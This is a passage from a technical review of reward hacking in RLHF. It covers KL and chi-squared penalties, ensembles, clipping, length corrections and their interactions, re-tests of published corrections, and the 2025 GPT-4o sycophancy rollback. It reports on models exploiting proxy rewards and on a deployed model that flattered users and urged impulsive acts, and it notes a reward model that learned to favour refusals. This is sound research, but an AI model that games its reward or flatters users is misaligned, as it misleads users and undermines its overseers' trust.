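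$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

Under this penalty, the optimal policy's probability ratio rises linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million harmful answer that scores 20 points above everything else, the KL-penalized policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same strength (β = 1), the policy gives it about 21 times in a million.

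The guarantee relies on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and let $C$ be the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the new policy's responses. The inequality bounds the reward model's average absolute error on the new policy's responses by $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Since $C$ is one plus twice the penalty, limiting the penalty also limits this error. The new policy can then perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. Without pessimism, such guarantees usually require the data to cover every policy that training might produce.

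For best-of-n, the corresponding bound on the shortfall in true reward eventually grows with $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where the shortfall itself grows this way. With the chi-squared penalty at the right strength, the shortfall stays within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many responses the developer samples. Here $C$ is the value for the policy used as the comparison.

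But a shared bias is part of ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in every case. This bound is 0.1 when ε is 0.1 and $C$ is 16. Collecting more comparisons reduces ε only if the raters' choices follow the true reward, as the 2024 paper assumes. The penalty also doesn't move the policy away from a bias. In the three-feature example, the probability ratio depends only on the score, so the policy moves in the same direction as before and the bias's share stays at 0.33.

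In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on a policy's ordinary answers to school math problems (GSM8K). The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they chose among 512 responses.

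| Problems | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Much of the gain on GSM8K came from preventing a decline in accuracy at large n. At the best n for each method, accuracy was 79.3% with the reward alone and 82.6% with the penalty. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical response worked better than using the reward model at all.

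This kind of penalty can catch a shared bias if exploiting the bias produces unusual text. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from near the top of the ranking to 996th of 1,000. But the penalty would miss a bias toward a common style, and it could lower the reward for an unusually good answer.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead prepare for every true reward that has a given correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy. Let $\hat r$ be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, and let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence without the factor of one half. If the true reward has the same scale, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

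$$\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]^2}.$$

The second square root measures the part of the policy's movement that the proxy reward doesn't account for. In the worst case, the unknown part of the true reward counts entirely against this movement. At ρ = 0.4, the value used for language models, each unit of this movement lowers the worst-case reward by 0.92, while each unit of proxy reward raises it by only 0.4.

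This guarantee holds even if every available reward model shares a bias, provided the policy gives only responses that the reference policy could also give. But a developer can't measure ρ without the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The formula also doesn't penalize the policy for moving in proportion to the proxy reward, so it doesn't reduce the fraction of that movement that comes from a shared bias.

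They tested the method in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and RLHF. For RLHF, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. An ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy. Their method, which optimizes the worst case, had a better worst-case result than the ensemble and was competitive in true reward.

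A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible worst cases. It did best when the list of features was right, but did less well when the evaluation included features missing from training.

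## Experiments that vary several regularizers together

Developers who use pessimism usually add a KL penalty, and often a length penalty or a limit on large rewards. Each of these regularizers (restraints on how training optimizes the reward) can change the effect of the others. An experiment that varies only one correction can't show whether that correction's effect would reverse if another were already in place.

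### The two-by-two design

The earlier test for offsetting errors, which compares policies trained with neither correction, A alone, B alone and both, is a two-by-two design. Write $Y_0$, $Y_A$, $Y_B$ and $Y_{AB}$ for the policies' true rewards. The interaction is the effect of both corrections minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$(Y_{AB} - Y_0) - \big[(Y_A - Y_0) + (Y_B - Y_0)\big] = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0.$$

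The scores in this table are made up:

| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps alone, the pair does harm | 50 | 54 | 53 | 46 | −11 |
| Each does harm alone, the pair helps | 50 | 46 | 47 | 55 | +12 |

A developer who tested the corrections one at a time would wrongly adopt both in the first case and wrongly reject both in the second. The first case could arise if both corrections target the same flaw and together overcorrect it. The second case is one of offsetting errors, as with the polluting monopoly.

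An interaction between two corrections doesn't by itself make either one harmful. If correction A alone adds 4 points, correction B alone adds 3 and the two together add 5 instead of 7, the interaction is −2, but using both is still best.

In the earlier linear-Gaussian model, the interaction in true reward minus the KL penalty between deleting errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ is $-\Sigma_{12}e_1e_2/\beta$. In the length and confidence example, it is 0.8.

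Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many training runs per policy, because the estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two.

### KL penalties and ensembles

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the set-up that many of these experiments use. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of these labels and trained policies to maximize the proxy reward. Under reinforcement learning, the true reward closely followed $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This curve rises, peaks and then falls as $d$ grows.

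The strength of the KL penalty did not affect this curve. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier along it. At a given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy reward but no higher true reward. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the same formula fits policies trained with DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of true reward.

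Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar set-up to vary the ensemble rule, the KL penalty and the label noise. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO on ensembles of five small reward models. The ensemble's reward was the mean of the five scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The labels were either clean or had 25% of them flipped.

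Combining the pessimistic rules with a small KL penalty worked better than using either alone. Without a penalty, the two rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of true reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered true reward considerably.

At every KL penalty strength tested with noisy labels, the pessimistic rules did at least as well as a single reward model, and at small penalties they did much better. The two regularizers seem to partly substitute for each other, which is a negative interaction, but neither made the other harmful. If a KL penalty mainly acts like early stopping, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the small penalty may have helped by slowing the policy before it passed the peak in true reward.

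Whether ensembles help more when labels are noisy depends on the measure. Under best-of-n, they raised true reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The win rates were nearly the same, however: answers chosen with the variance penalty beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. A percentage gain can be larger simply because the starting value is smaller. A reversal of sign, like the one in the made-up table, doesn't depend on the scale in this way.

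The main PPO comparison used three seeds and the best KL penalty for each method, but most other PPO settings had only one seed. The labels came from the model that defined the true reward, with some flipped at random, so they contained no systematic bias that all the ensemble's members would learn. The experiment therefore can't test how pessimism interacts with a shared bias.

### Limits on large rewards

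A KL penalty can fail completely if reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

Suppose that under the reference policy a response scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. If a new policy gives such responses with probability $10/t$, they add at least 10 to its average score. The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference is about 0.08 when $t$ is 1,000, and only 0.00015 when $t$ is one million. The policy barely changes, so its true reward barely changes either. If the reference policy's probability were instead $e^{-t}$, adding 10 to the average would require a KL divergence of about 10 for both values of $t$.

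Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β shrinks. Length bias violates the independence condition when length is correlated with quality. The scores they sampled from two public reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, so failures caused by heavy-tailed error may be rare with current reward models.

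Capping each response's score rules out the failure, so with heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty might do nothing alone but work well with a cap. The cap has to apply to individual scores. If it applied to the policy's average score instead, a policy could get almost all of the available reward at nearly zero KL divergence, and the best policies would be no better than the reference policy.

Experiments with ordinary reward models have found the opposite interaction. *ODIN* (2024) reports joint sweeps of several PPO settings on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without reward clipping, a stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing longer but lowered GPT-4's rating of them. With clipping, the penalty's strength made little difference near the starting policy's answer length. A tighter limit on the size of each policy update gained about 2.5 points at a given length without clipping, but with clipping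 it was hard to tell which limit was best. Clipping and KL penalties both discourage the policy from pursuing very high scores, so each has less effect when the other is present.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect to lowering the ceiling on the reward. Both changes lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. They then compared several methods on a 2-billion-parameter policy with β fixed at 0.005. The table lists length-controlled win rates against the starting policy, as judged by an AI model.

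| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the score's lead over a reference answer | 70.8% |

The sigmoid turns every score into a number between 0 and 1, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger at the same β. Since raising β also helped the unchanged reward, some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from this change of scale. Tuning β separately for each reward would show how much.

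The sigmoid helped less under GRPO than under PPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO has no critic, a second network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. Another reason could be that GRPO already standardizes rewards.

### How KL penalties, length and standardization affect each other

Some interactions follow directly from the way training programs apply these corrections.

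In PPO, the reward model's score is usually applied at the last token, while the KL penalty applies to every token, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. Suppose the policy's log-probability exceeds the reference policy's by an average of 0.01 per token. The total penalty is then 2β for a 200-token answer and 4β for a 400-token one, so the KL penalty also acts as a length penalty. This effect disappears at the exact optimum, where the total log-ratio for an answer depends only on its reward. But training usually stops long before that, so longer answers still tend to accumulate a larger penalty.

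GRPO averages the KL penalty over each answer's tokens, so longer answers don't get a larger one. A length penalty tuned for PPO may therefore be too weak for GRPO, even at the same β.

GRPO also averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer. If a wrong answer has a standardized reward of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 when it has 1,000. *BFS-PO* (2026) points out that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and puts long correct ones at a disadvantage. A length penalty can offset the first effect. If the developer then switches to a GRPO variant without this averaging, such as DAPO, the same length penalty may be too strong.

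In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues tested length penalties at different KL strengths (β), training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. The penalty improved the win rate after adjustment for length. But overoptimization remained, and over part of the range of β the penalized policy did worse than the unpenalized one. This agrees with Park and colleagues' results, in which the same penalty clearly lowered the win rate only at β = 0.05, so a test at a single β could have missed the harm.

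Standardization can magnify a small length penalty, as Li and colleagues found for groups in which every answer is wrong. The same can happen when every answer is right. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a reward of 0 for a wrong answer to a math problem and between 1 − α and 1 for a correct one, with more for shorter answers. Suppose every answer in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly over this range. Their mean is $1 - \alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer's standardized reward is

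$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}.$$

When the answers in a group differ in reward only because of their length, standardization cancels the strength α of the length penalty, so reducing α does not reduce the pressure to shorten answers. At α = 0.1, standardization multiplies differences due to length by about 35 in such a group, but only by about 2 in a group where half the answers are wrong.

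In the experiment, combining standardization with a length penalty quickly shortened answers and sharply reduced accuracy. Without standardization, a length penalty with α = 0.1 shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions by 30% on one set of problems and reduced accuracy by only 1%. A full two-by-two comparison would also need a policy trained with standardization but no length penalty.

Other penalties can have the same problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, reports that penalizing answers for mixing languages lowered coding performance. The penalty probably did this by favoring wrong answers in one language when no answer in a group was both correct and in one language.

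The effect of standardization also depends on how hard the problems are. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares training with and without division by the standard deviation on easy and hard math problems. On easy problems, where nearly all answers soon earn the same reward, removing the division made training more stable and the model more accurate. On hard problems, where rewards vary more, removing it made little difference.

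Standardization can also cancel a correction entirely. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if a developer multiplies all the right-or-wrong rewards for a prompt by the same factor, standardization removes that factor. The developer can avoid this by applying the factor after standardizing or by changing β for that prompt. Standardization only partly removes a nonlinear change to continuous scores, such as a sigmoid.

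An experiment that varies standardization and a noise-robust loss together could show an interaction caused only by scale. Lamparth and colleagues define a scale-invariant version of their length correction, which would help separate such interactions from those between flaws.

### Ablations of whole training recipes

Developers often add several regularizers at once when training becomes unstable. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes combining a KL penalty, a loss averaged first within each answer and then across answers, and a reward standardized within a group and then squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Each row of the table gives results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model at the best point before training collapsed.

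| Regularizers | Step | Arena-Hard | Adjusted for style | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| KL penalty and averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| All three | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Bounding the reward kept training stable for longer and raised the Arena-Hard score by 2.1 points, but it lowered the style-adjusted score by 0.8 points, so some of the gain may have come from length or formatting. Because the corrections were added in a fixed order, the measured effect of bounding the reward includes any interaction with the averaging.

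With a much stronger 72-billion-parameter reward model, the policy did slightly better without the bundled regularizers, scoring 91.0 instead of 90.0 on Arena-Hard and 75.0 instead of 73.8 on AIME 2025. Regularizers may matter most when the reward model is weak, but the comparisons with the weaker and stronger reward models also used different starting policies.

The same work includes one complete two-by-two experiment, on repairing software bugs. The reward was the similarity between the policy's repair and a human one. The experiment varied how similarity was measured (by comparing the text or by asking another language model) and whether similarities below 0.5 were set to zero. The table gives the share of bugs the policies fixed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

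| Similarity measure | Low values kept | Low values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Language model | 42.3% | 42.1% |

Setting low scores to zero helped when the scores came from text comparison and hurt when they came from a language model, an interaction of −0.6 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes this to low text similarities being unreliable, while low scores from a language model still carry information. But the benchmark has only 500 problems, so each effect amounts to one or two problems. The averages cover four attempts per problem rather than four training runs, and differences this small could easily be noise.

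Other ablations change too much at once to isolate an interaction. *DLER* (2025) combines a limit on answer length with rewards standardized across the whole batch, looser limits on policy updates, and the removal of prompts that give an unbalanced signal. The full recipe recovered all the accuracy lost with batch-wise standardization alone, but this doesn't show which of the other changes was responsible. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a length penalty slightly lowered performance when training already used a strict reward for correct formatting. Measuring the interaction would require testing the penalty without the format reward as well.

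*Aryabhata 2* (2026) and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) both dropped the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. Aryabhata 2 dropped the KL penalty because the reference policy didn't fit in memory. Several of the Nemotron 3.5 runs kept penalties for overlong answers. Earlier experiments held the two dropped components fixed, so the old settings for these length penalties may no longer be suitable.

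### How much factorial evidence exists

| Study | Varied together | Measure of quality | KL strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Ensemble rule, KL penalty, label noise | Larger reward model | Several values |
| *ODIN* | KL penalty, update limits, reward clipping | GPT-4, at equal length | Several values |
| Rafailov and colleagues (2024) | Length penalty, KL penalty | GPT-4 | Several values |
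| Fu and colleagues | Sigmoid reward, training algorithm | AI judge | Not tuned for each reward |
| *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* | Length penalty, standardization | Correct answers | 0.001 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, bug repair | Similarity measure, cutoff | Bugs fixed | No penalty |

The evidence is best for pairs of regularizers that include the KL penalty. It suggests that general restraints, such as pessimism, clipping and KL penalties, partly substitute for one another. There is much less evidence about corrections for specific flaws. None of these experiments varies a length correction together with a correction for confidence or agreement, which is the comparison that could reveal offsetting errors. Most also appear to use only one training run per setting.

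Repeated runs matter because results can vary widely between runs, as they did in Lamparth and colleagues' trivia experiment. Suppose a researcher crossed that experiment's stronger length penalty with a correction for confidence, again using four runs per setting, and the second correction didn't change the spread between runs. The interval for the interaction would be about ±0.17, a margin larger than the 0.15 loss of accuracy the researcher was trying to explain. Sixteen runs per setting would halve the width of the interval.

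## Re-tests of published corrections and a survey of what papers report

Often only the people who designed a correction have tested it. Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to the same five reward models and examined which responses the corrected models chose. They also surveyed 30 papers to count how many had measured a correction's effect on a trained policy.

### Subtracting a length curve

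Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of a true part and a bias that depends only on length, and that the true part has no average relation to length. Any trend in the scores as responses get longer is then bias. Their method estimates the trend by local regression:

1. For each response, take the third of the dataset closest to it in length.
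2. Fit a straight line to the scores of these responses, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Refit the line three times, each time giving less weight to responses with scores far from it.
4. Subtract the line's value at the response's own length from its score.

The lines together form a curve, so the method can fit a length preference that flattens out, which a fixed penalty per word can't do. But if longer answers really are better on average, the method removes that information too.

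On RewardBench, the calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. Always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of RewardBench's pairs right, so the benchmark favors corrections against length and the gain is weak evidence for the calibration. Accuracy was highest when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated trend, which would leave a typical reward model preferring short answers.

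They also trained policies with DPO. For each prompt, they used a reward model to pick the best and worst of five responses as a training pair. The table lists the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for each fraction of the trend subtracted.

| Policy | Reward model | None | 40% | 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FsfairX | 41.8 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | GRM | 41.0 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
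| Gemma-2-9B | FsfairX | 62.8 | 62.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GRM | 63.2 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 70.5 |

The full correction did best in every row. A plain penalty of one point per 1,000 characters achieved most of the gain, with win rates of 48.4 in the second row and 67.5 in the third.

Calibrating for two features at once helped less than calibrating for length alone. On RewardBench, the average gain was 2.93 points for length, 1.86 for Markdown formatting and 2.58 for both, an interaction of −2.21 points. The joint method doesn't account for possible correlation between the two features. This result comes from a fixed benchmark, so it doesn't show how the two corrections would interact in training.

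### Removing a direction from the reward model

The method of Fein and colleagues is the projection described earlier, which removes the "length" component from the reward model's internal state $h$. If the vector $p$ has length one and points in the "length" direction, the corrected state is

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With α at 1, this removes the component completely, and a smaller α removes only part of it.

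The correction worked well on the school math problems described earlier. It raised how often AllenAI's reward model scored a padded correct answer above a wrong one from 56.2% to 75.5%, and barely changed the model's accuracy with short correct answers. DeBERTa, the older reward model that favors long answers, fell from 83.7% to 46.6% with padded answers. It was no better than chance with short answers, so its earlier accuracy with padded ones had come from their length.

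The method also reduced the effect of hedging. Before the correction, a hedge in front of the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the reward model. Afterwards, the effect was within 4 points of zero for all five models. Reward models can also favor an answer because of its position in a list of options, and the method reduced this bias for some models but not others.

On multiple-choice math problems, the correction meant to reduce agreement with the user made AllenAI's model favor a user's wrong suggestion more often, in 89% of cases instead of 76%. It also made the model benefit less from correct suggestions. When the model would otherwise have chosen wrongly, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 28% of the time, down from 96% before the correction.

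Fein and colleagues looked for the reason by training a simple linear classifier on the internal states, removing the direction it relied on, and training a second. For length in AllenAI's model, the first classifier separated long from short answers almost perfectly (0.996, where 0.5 is chance), and the second was at chance. A classifier trained to separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones reached only 0.49 to 0.77 on the first attempt, so there was no clear direction to remove. They also count a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant.

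To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark. The length correction lowered the average from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their statistical test ruled out a drop of more than 5 points, but 5 points is about the spread among the five best reward models on the leaderboard. They did not train any policies.

### Both corrections on the same reward models

For the re-test, Lamparth and colleagues used best-of-n with 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They did not tune either correction's settings to individual reward models.

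The calibration succeeded by the measure it targets, which is the correlation between score and length when AlpacaEval responses to all prompts are pooled. The average size of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table instead gives correlations among responses to the same prompt. The win rates compare the responses chosen with and without each correction, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
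|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The calibration reversed the preference for length in all three Skywork models and strengthened AllenAI's existing preference for short answers. Calibration lowered the win rate for two reward models, raised it for two and made no clear difference for the fifth. Removing the direction helped four of the models and hurt one.

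On GSM8K math problems, the calibration instead left every reward model with a preference for longer answers.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, calibrated | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, direction removed | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI 8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
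| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

Only two accuracies changed by more than a point. Removing the direction raised accuracy by 3.6 points with DeBERTa, and the calibration lowered it by 3.6 points with AllenAI's model. A change of 3.6 points is about 29 of the 807 test questions.

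### How a pooled correlation can mislead

Suppose one prompt asks for a short explanation and another for an essay. Each prompt has two equally good answers, and the reward model scores them equally.

| Prompt | Words | Score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Explanation | 300 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Essay | 500 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Essay | 700 | 6 | 0.4 |

Length does not affect the reward model's scores within either prompt. But essays are longer and happen to get higher scores, so the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.89. The best-fit line through the four points rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting this line from the scores reduces the pooled correlation to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 1.6 points less than the shorter one.

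Training responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, GRPO subtracts each group's average, and the formula for the optimal policy normalizes probabilities separately for each prompt. The overall level of a prompt's scores is also arbitrary. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centered version of the correction, which ignores these levels. In the example, it would estimate no length bias and subtract nothing.

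The opposite result on math probably has a similar cause. A weak policy often fails hard problems, which tend to need long solutions, so long answers score lower across prompts. Correcting for that trend adds a reward for length within each prompt.

### How much the re-test shows

Best-of-64 moves the policy to a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the reference policy whichever reward model is used, so a change in optimization strength can't explain the losses. The correction could have lost information, overshot or exposed a second flaw. Lamparth and colleagues did not vary the calibration's strength or measure features other than length, so their results can't show which of these caused the losses.

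The correlation within prompts is also an imperfect predictor of the win rate. Removing the direction brought AllenAI's correlation close to zero but produced the lowest win rate in the re-test. AllenAI's model had also lost 1.9 points on RewardBench2 under a version of this correction built from math answers, so the direction may carry information about quality. The calibrated Skywork Qwen 0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers, but its win rate was slightly better than before calibration.

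The calibration changed win rates only slightly, leaving them between 1.8 points below parity and 1.2 above. Length-controlled win rates don't fully remove the influence of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. A shift in length could therefore account for some of the apparent losses.

Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer helped run the re-test and also developed the direction-removal method, so the comparison of the two corrections was not independent. The design also favored their method, because they built the AlpacaEval direction from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt and then judged both corrections by the correlation within prompts. A fairer comparison would include the centered version of the calibration. They did report that their own method failed with AllenAI's model.

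The re-test doesn't contradict the gains that Huang and colleagues found with DPO, even though their training pairs also came from single prompts. Without calibration, their Llama policies' answers grew from about 1,970 characters to over 2,400, so their reward models probably gave higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt. The newer reward models in the re-test had little length bias to remove. A correction fitted to pooled data can help when this bias is present within prompts and overcorrect when there is little of it.

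### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then classified 30 published works by their evidence about trained policies or responses chosen by best-of-n.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not track a full set of other biases | 12 |
| Effect on the policy's true reward unmeasured, or not separated from other changes | 13 |

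The first group contains the two re-tested methods, the DPO length penalty of Park and colleagues, and two papers that both used length balancing. Three of the five also include settings where true reward rose. Five out of 30 is not an estimate of how often corrections fail, because Lamparth and colleagues re-tested only two of the methods, and researchers may be less likely to publish a correction that did badly.

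Some works in the second group tracked one or two other features. For example, Srivastava and colleagues found that their correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. In a separate best-of-n test, the policy refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often. None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that shifted in the trivia experiment.

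The third group includes corrections with only benchmark results. In one, researchers reweighted a reward model's training data to improve its score on RM-Bench. The model's accuracy fell by 44 points on a set of easy pairs, apparently because it had learned to score short refusals above long, helpful answers. Nobody trained a policy with this reward model, so it isn't known whether a policy would have learned to refuse more.

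No work in the survey provides enough evidence to establish a clean success, which requires a gain in true reward and no shift in any other unwanted feature. This standard is strict, and a lack of evidence for meeting it is not evidence of harm. Many of the 25 works without a recorded failure may describe effective corrections.

Independent attempts to reproduce corrections have been rare and hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues (2026) re-implemented ODIN, which discards the length part of a reward model, and found a win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% without a correction. But the policy they started from had a win rate of 17.0%, higher than after ODIN training, so the training run itself may have failed.

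More recent papers may report more. *BiasReducer* (2026), which describes a method for editing reward models, reports benchmark accuracy as well as tests with best-of-n and with GRPO training on policies from two model families.

### The recommended tests

Lamparth and colleagues first recommend comparing the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction, or at least the responses chosen by best-of-n. This would show whether the correction improved the answers, which a fixed evaluation set cannot show, according to their impossibility theorem. The judge's criteria for a good answer should differ from the reward model's.

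They would also measure features that the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They discovered the rise in confidence in the trivia experiment this way, and could not have told bias substitution from overcorrection by the drop in accuracy alone.

Developers should also report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction, which would show changes in optimization strength that accuracy misses. When Fein and colleagues corrected the Skywork Qwen 8B model for position bias, its accuracy on RewardBench2 changed by only 0.1 points, but the average score gap between good and bad responses shrank from 10.7 to 6.9. If all score differences shrank in proportion, this would affect KL-penalized training like raising β by about half.

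A fourth test, described earlier, applies the correction at several strengths. Fein and colleagues did this when they corrected reward models' preference for answers that state high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether the answer was right. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 with no correction to 0.33 with half the correction and 0.39 with all of it. For Skywork Llama 8B, it was 0.35 with none or half of the correction, but 0.13 with all of it.

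*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar sweep on trained policies, with a reward that initially favored short answers to math problems. With stronger length corrections, the change in answer length went from −35% to −4%, +13% and +34%. Testing only the full correction would have shown that answers got longer, but not that a weaker correction kept their length almost constant. As shown earlier, though, a sweep can't identify offsetting errors.

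The last test repeats the comparison with a second reference policy from a different model family. If the correction helps one policy and harms the other, a developer with a third policy would need to test the correction on that policy too.

Running all of these tests with two reference policies, four strengths (including none) and four runs of each combination would take 32 training runs, compared with 12 in the trivia experiment. Best-of-n would take much less compute, but it can't detect harm from a change in the scale of the scores.

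## Sycophancy and side effects in deployed models

Most of the recommended tests require training runs that only a model's developer can do. For deployed models, outsiders mostly rely on what companies write after something has gone wrong. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

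### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

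OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on May 2. The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

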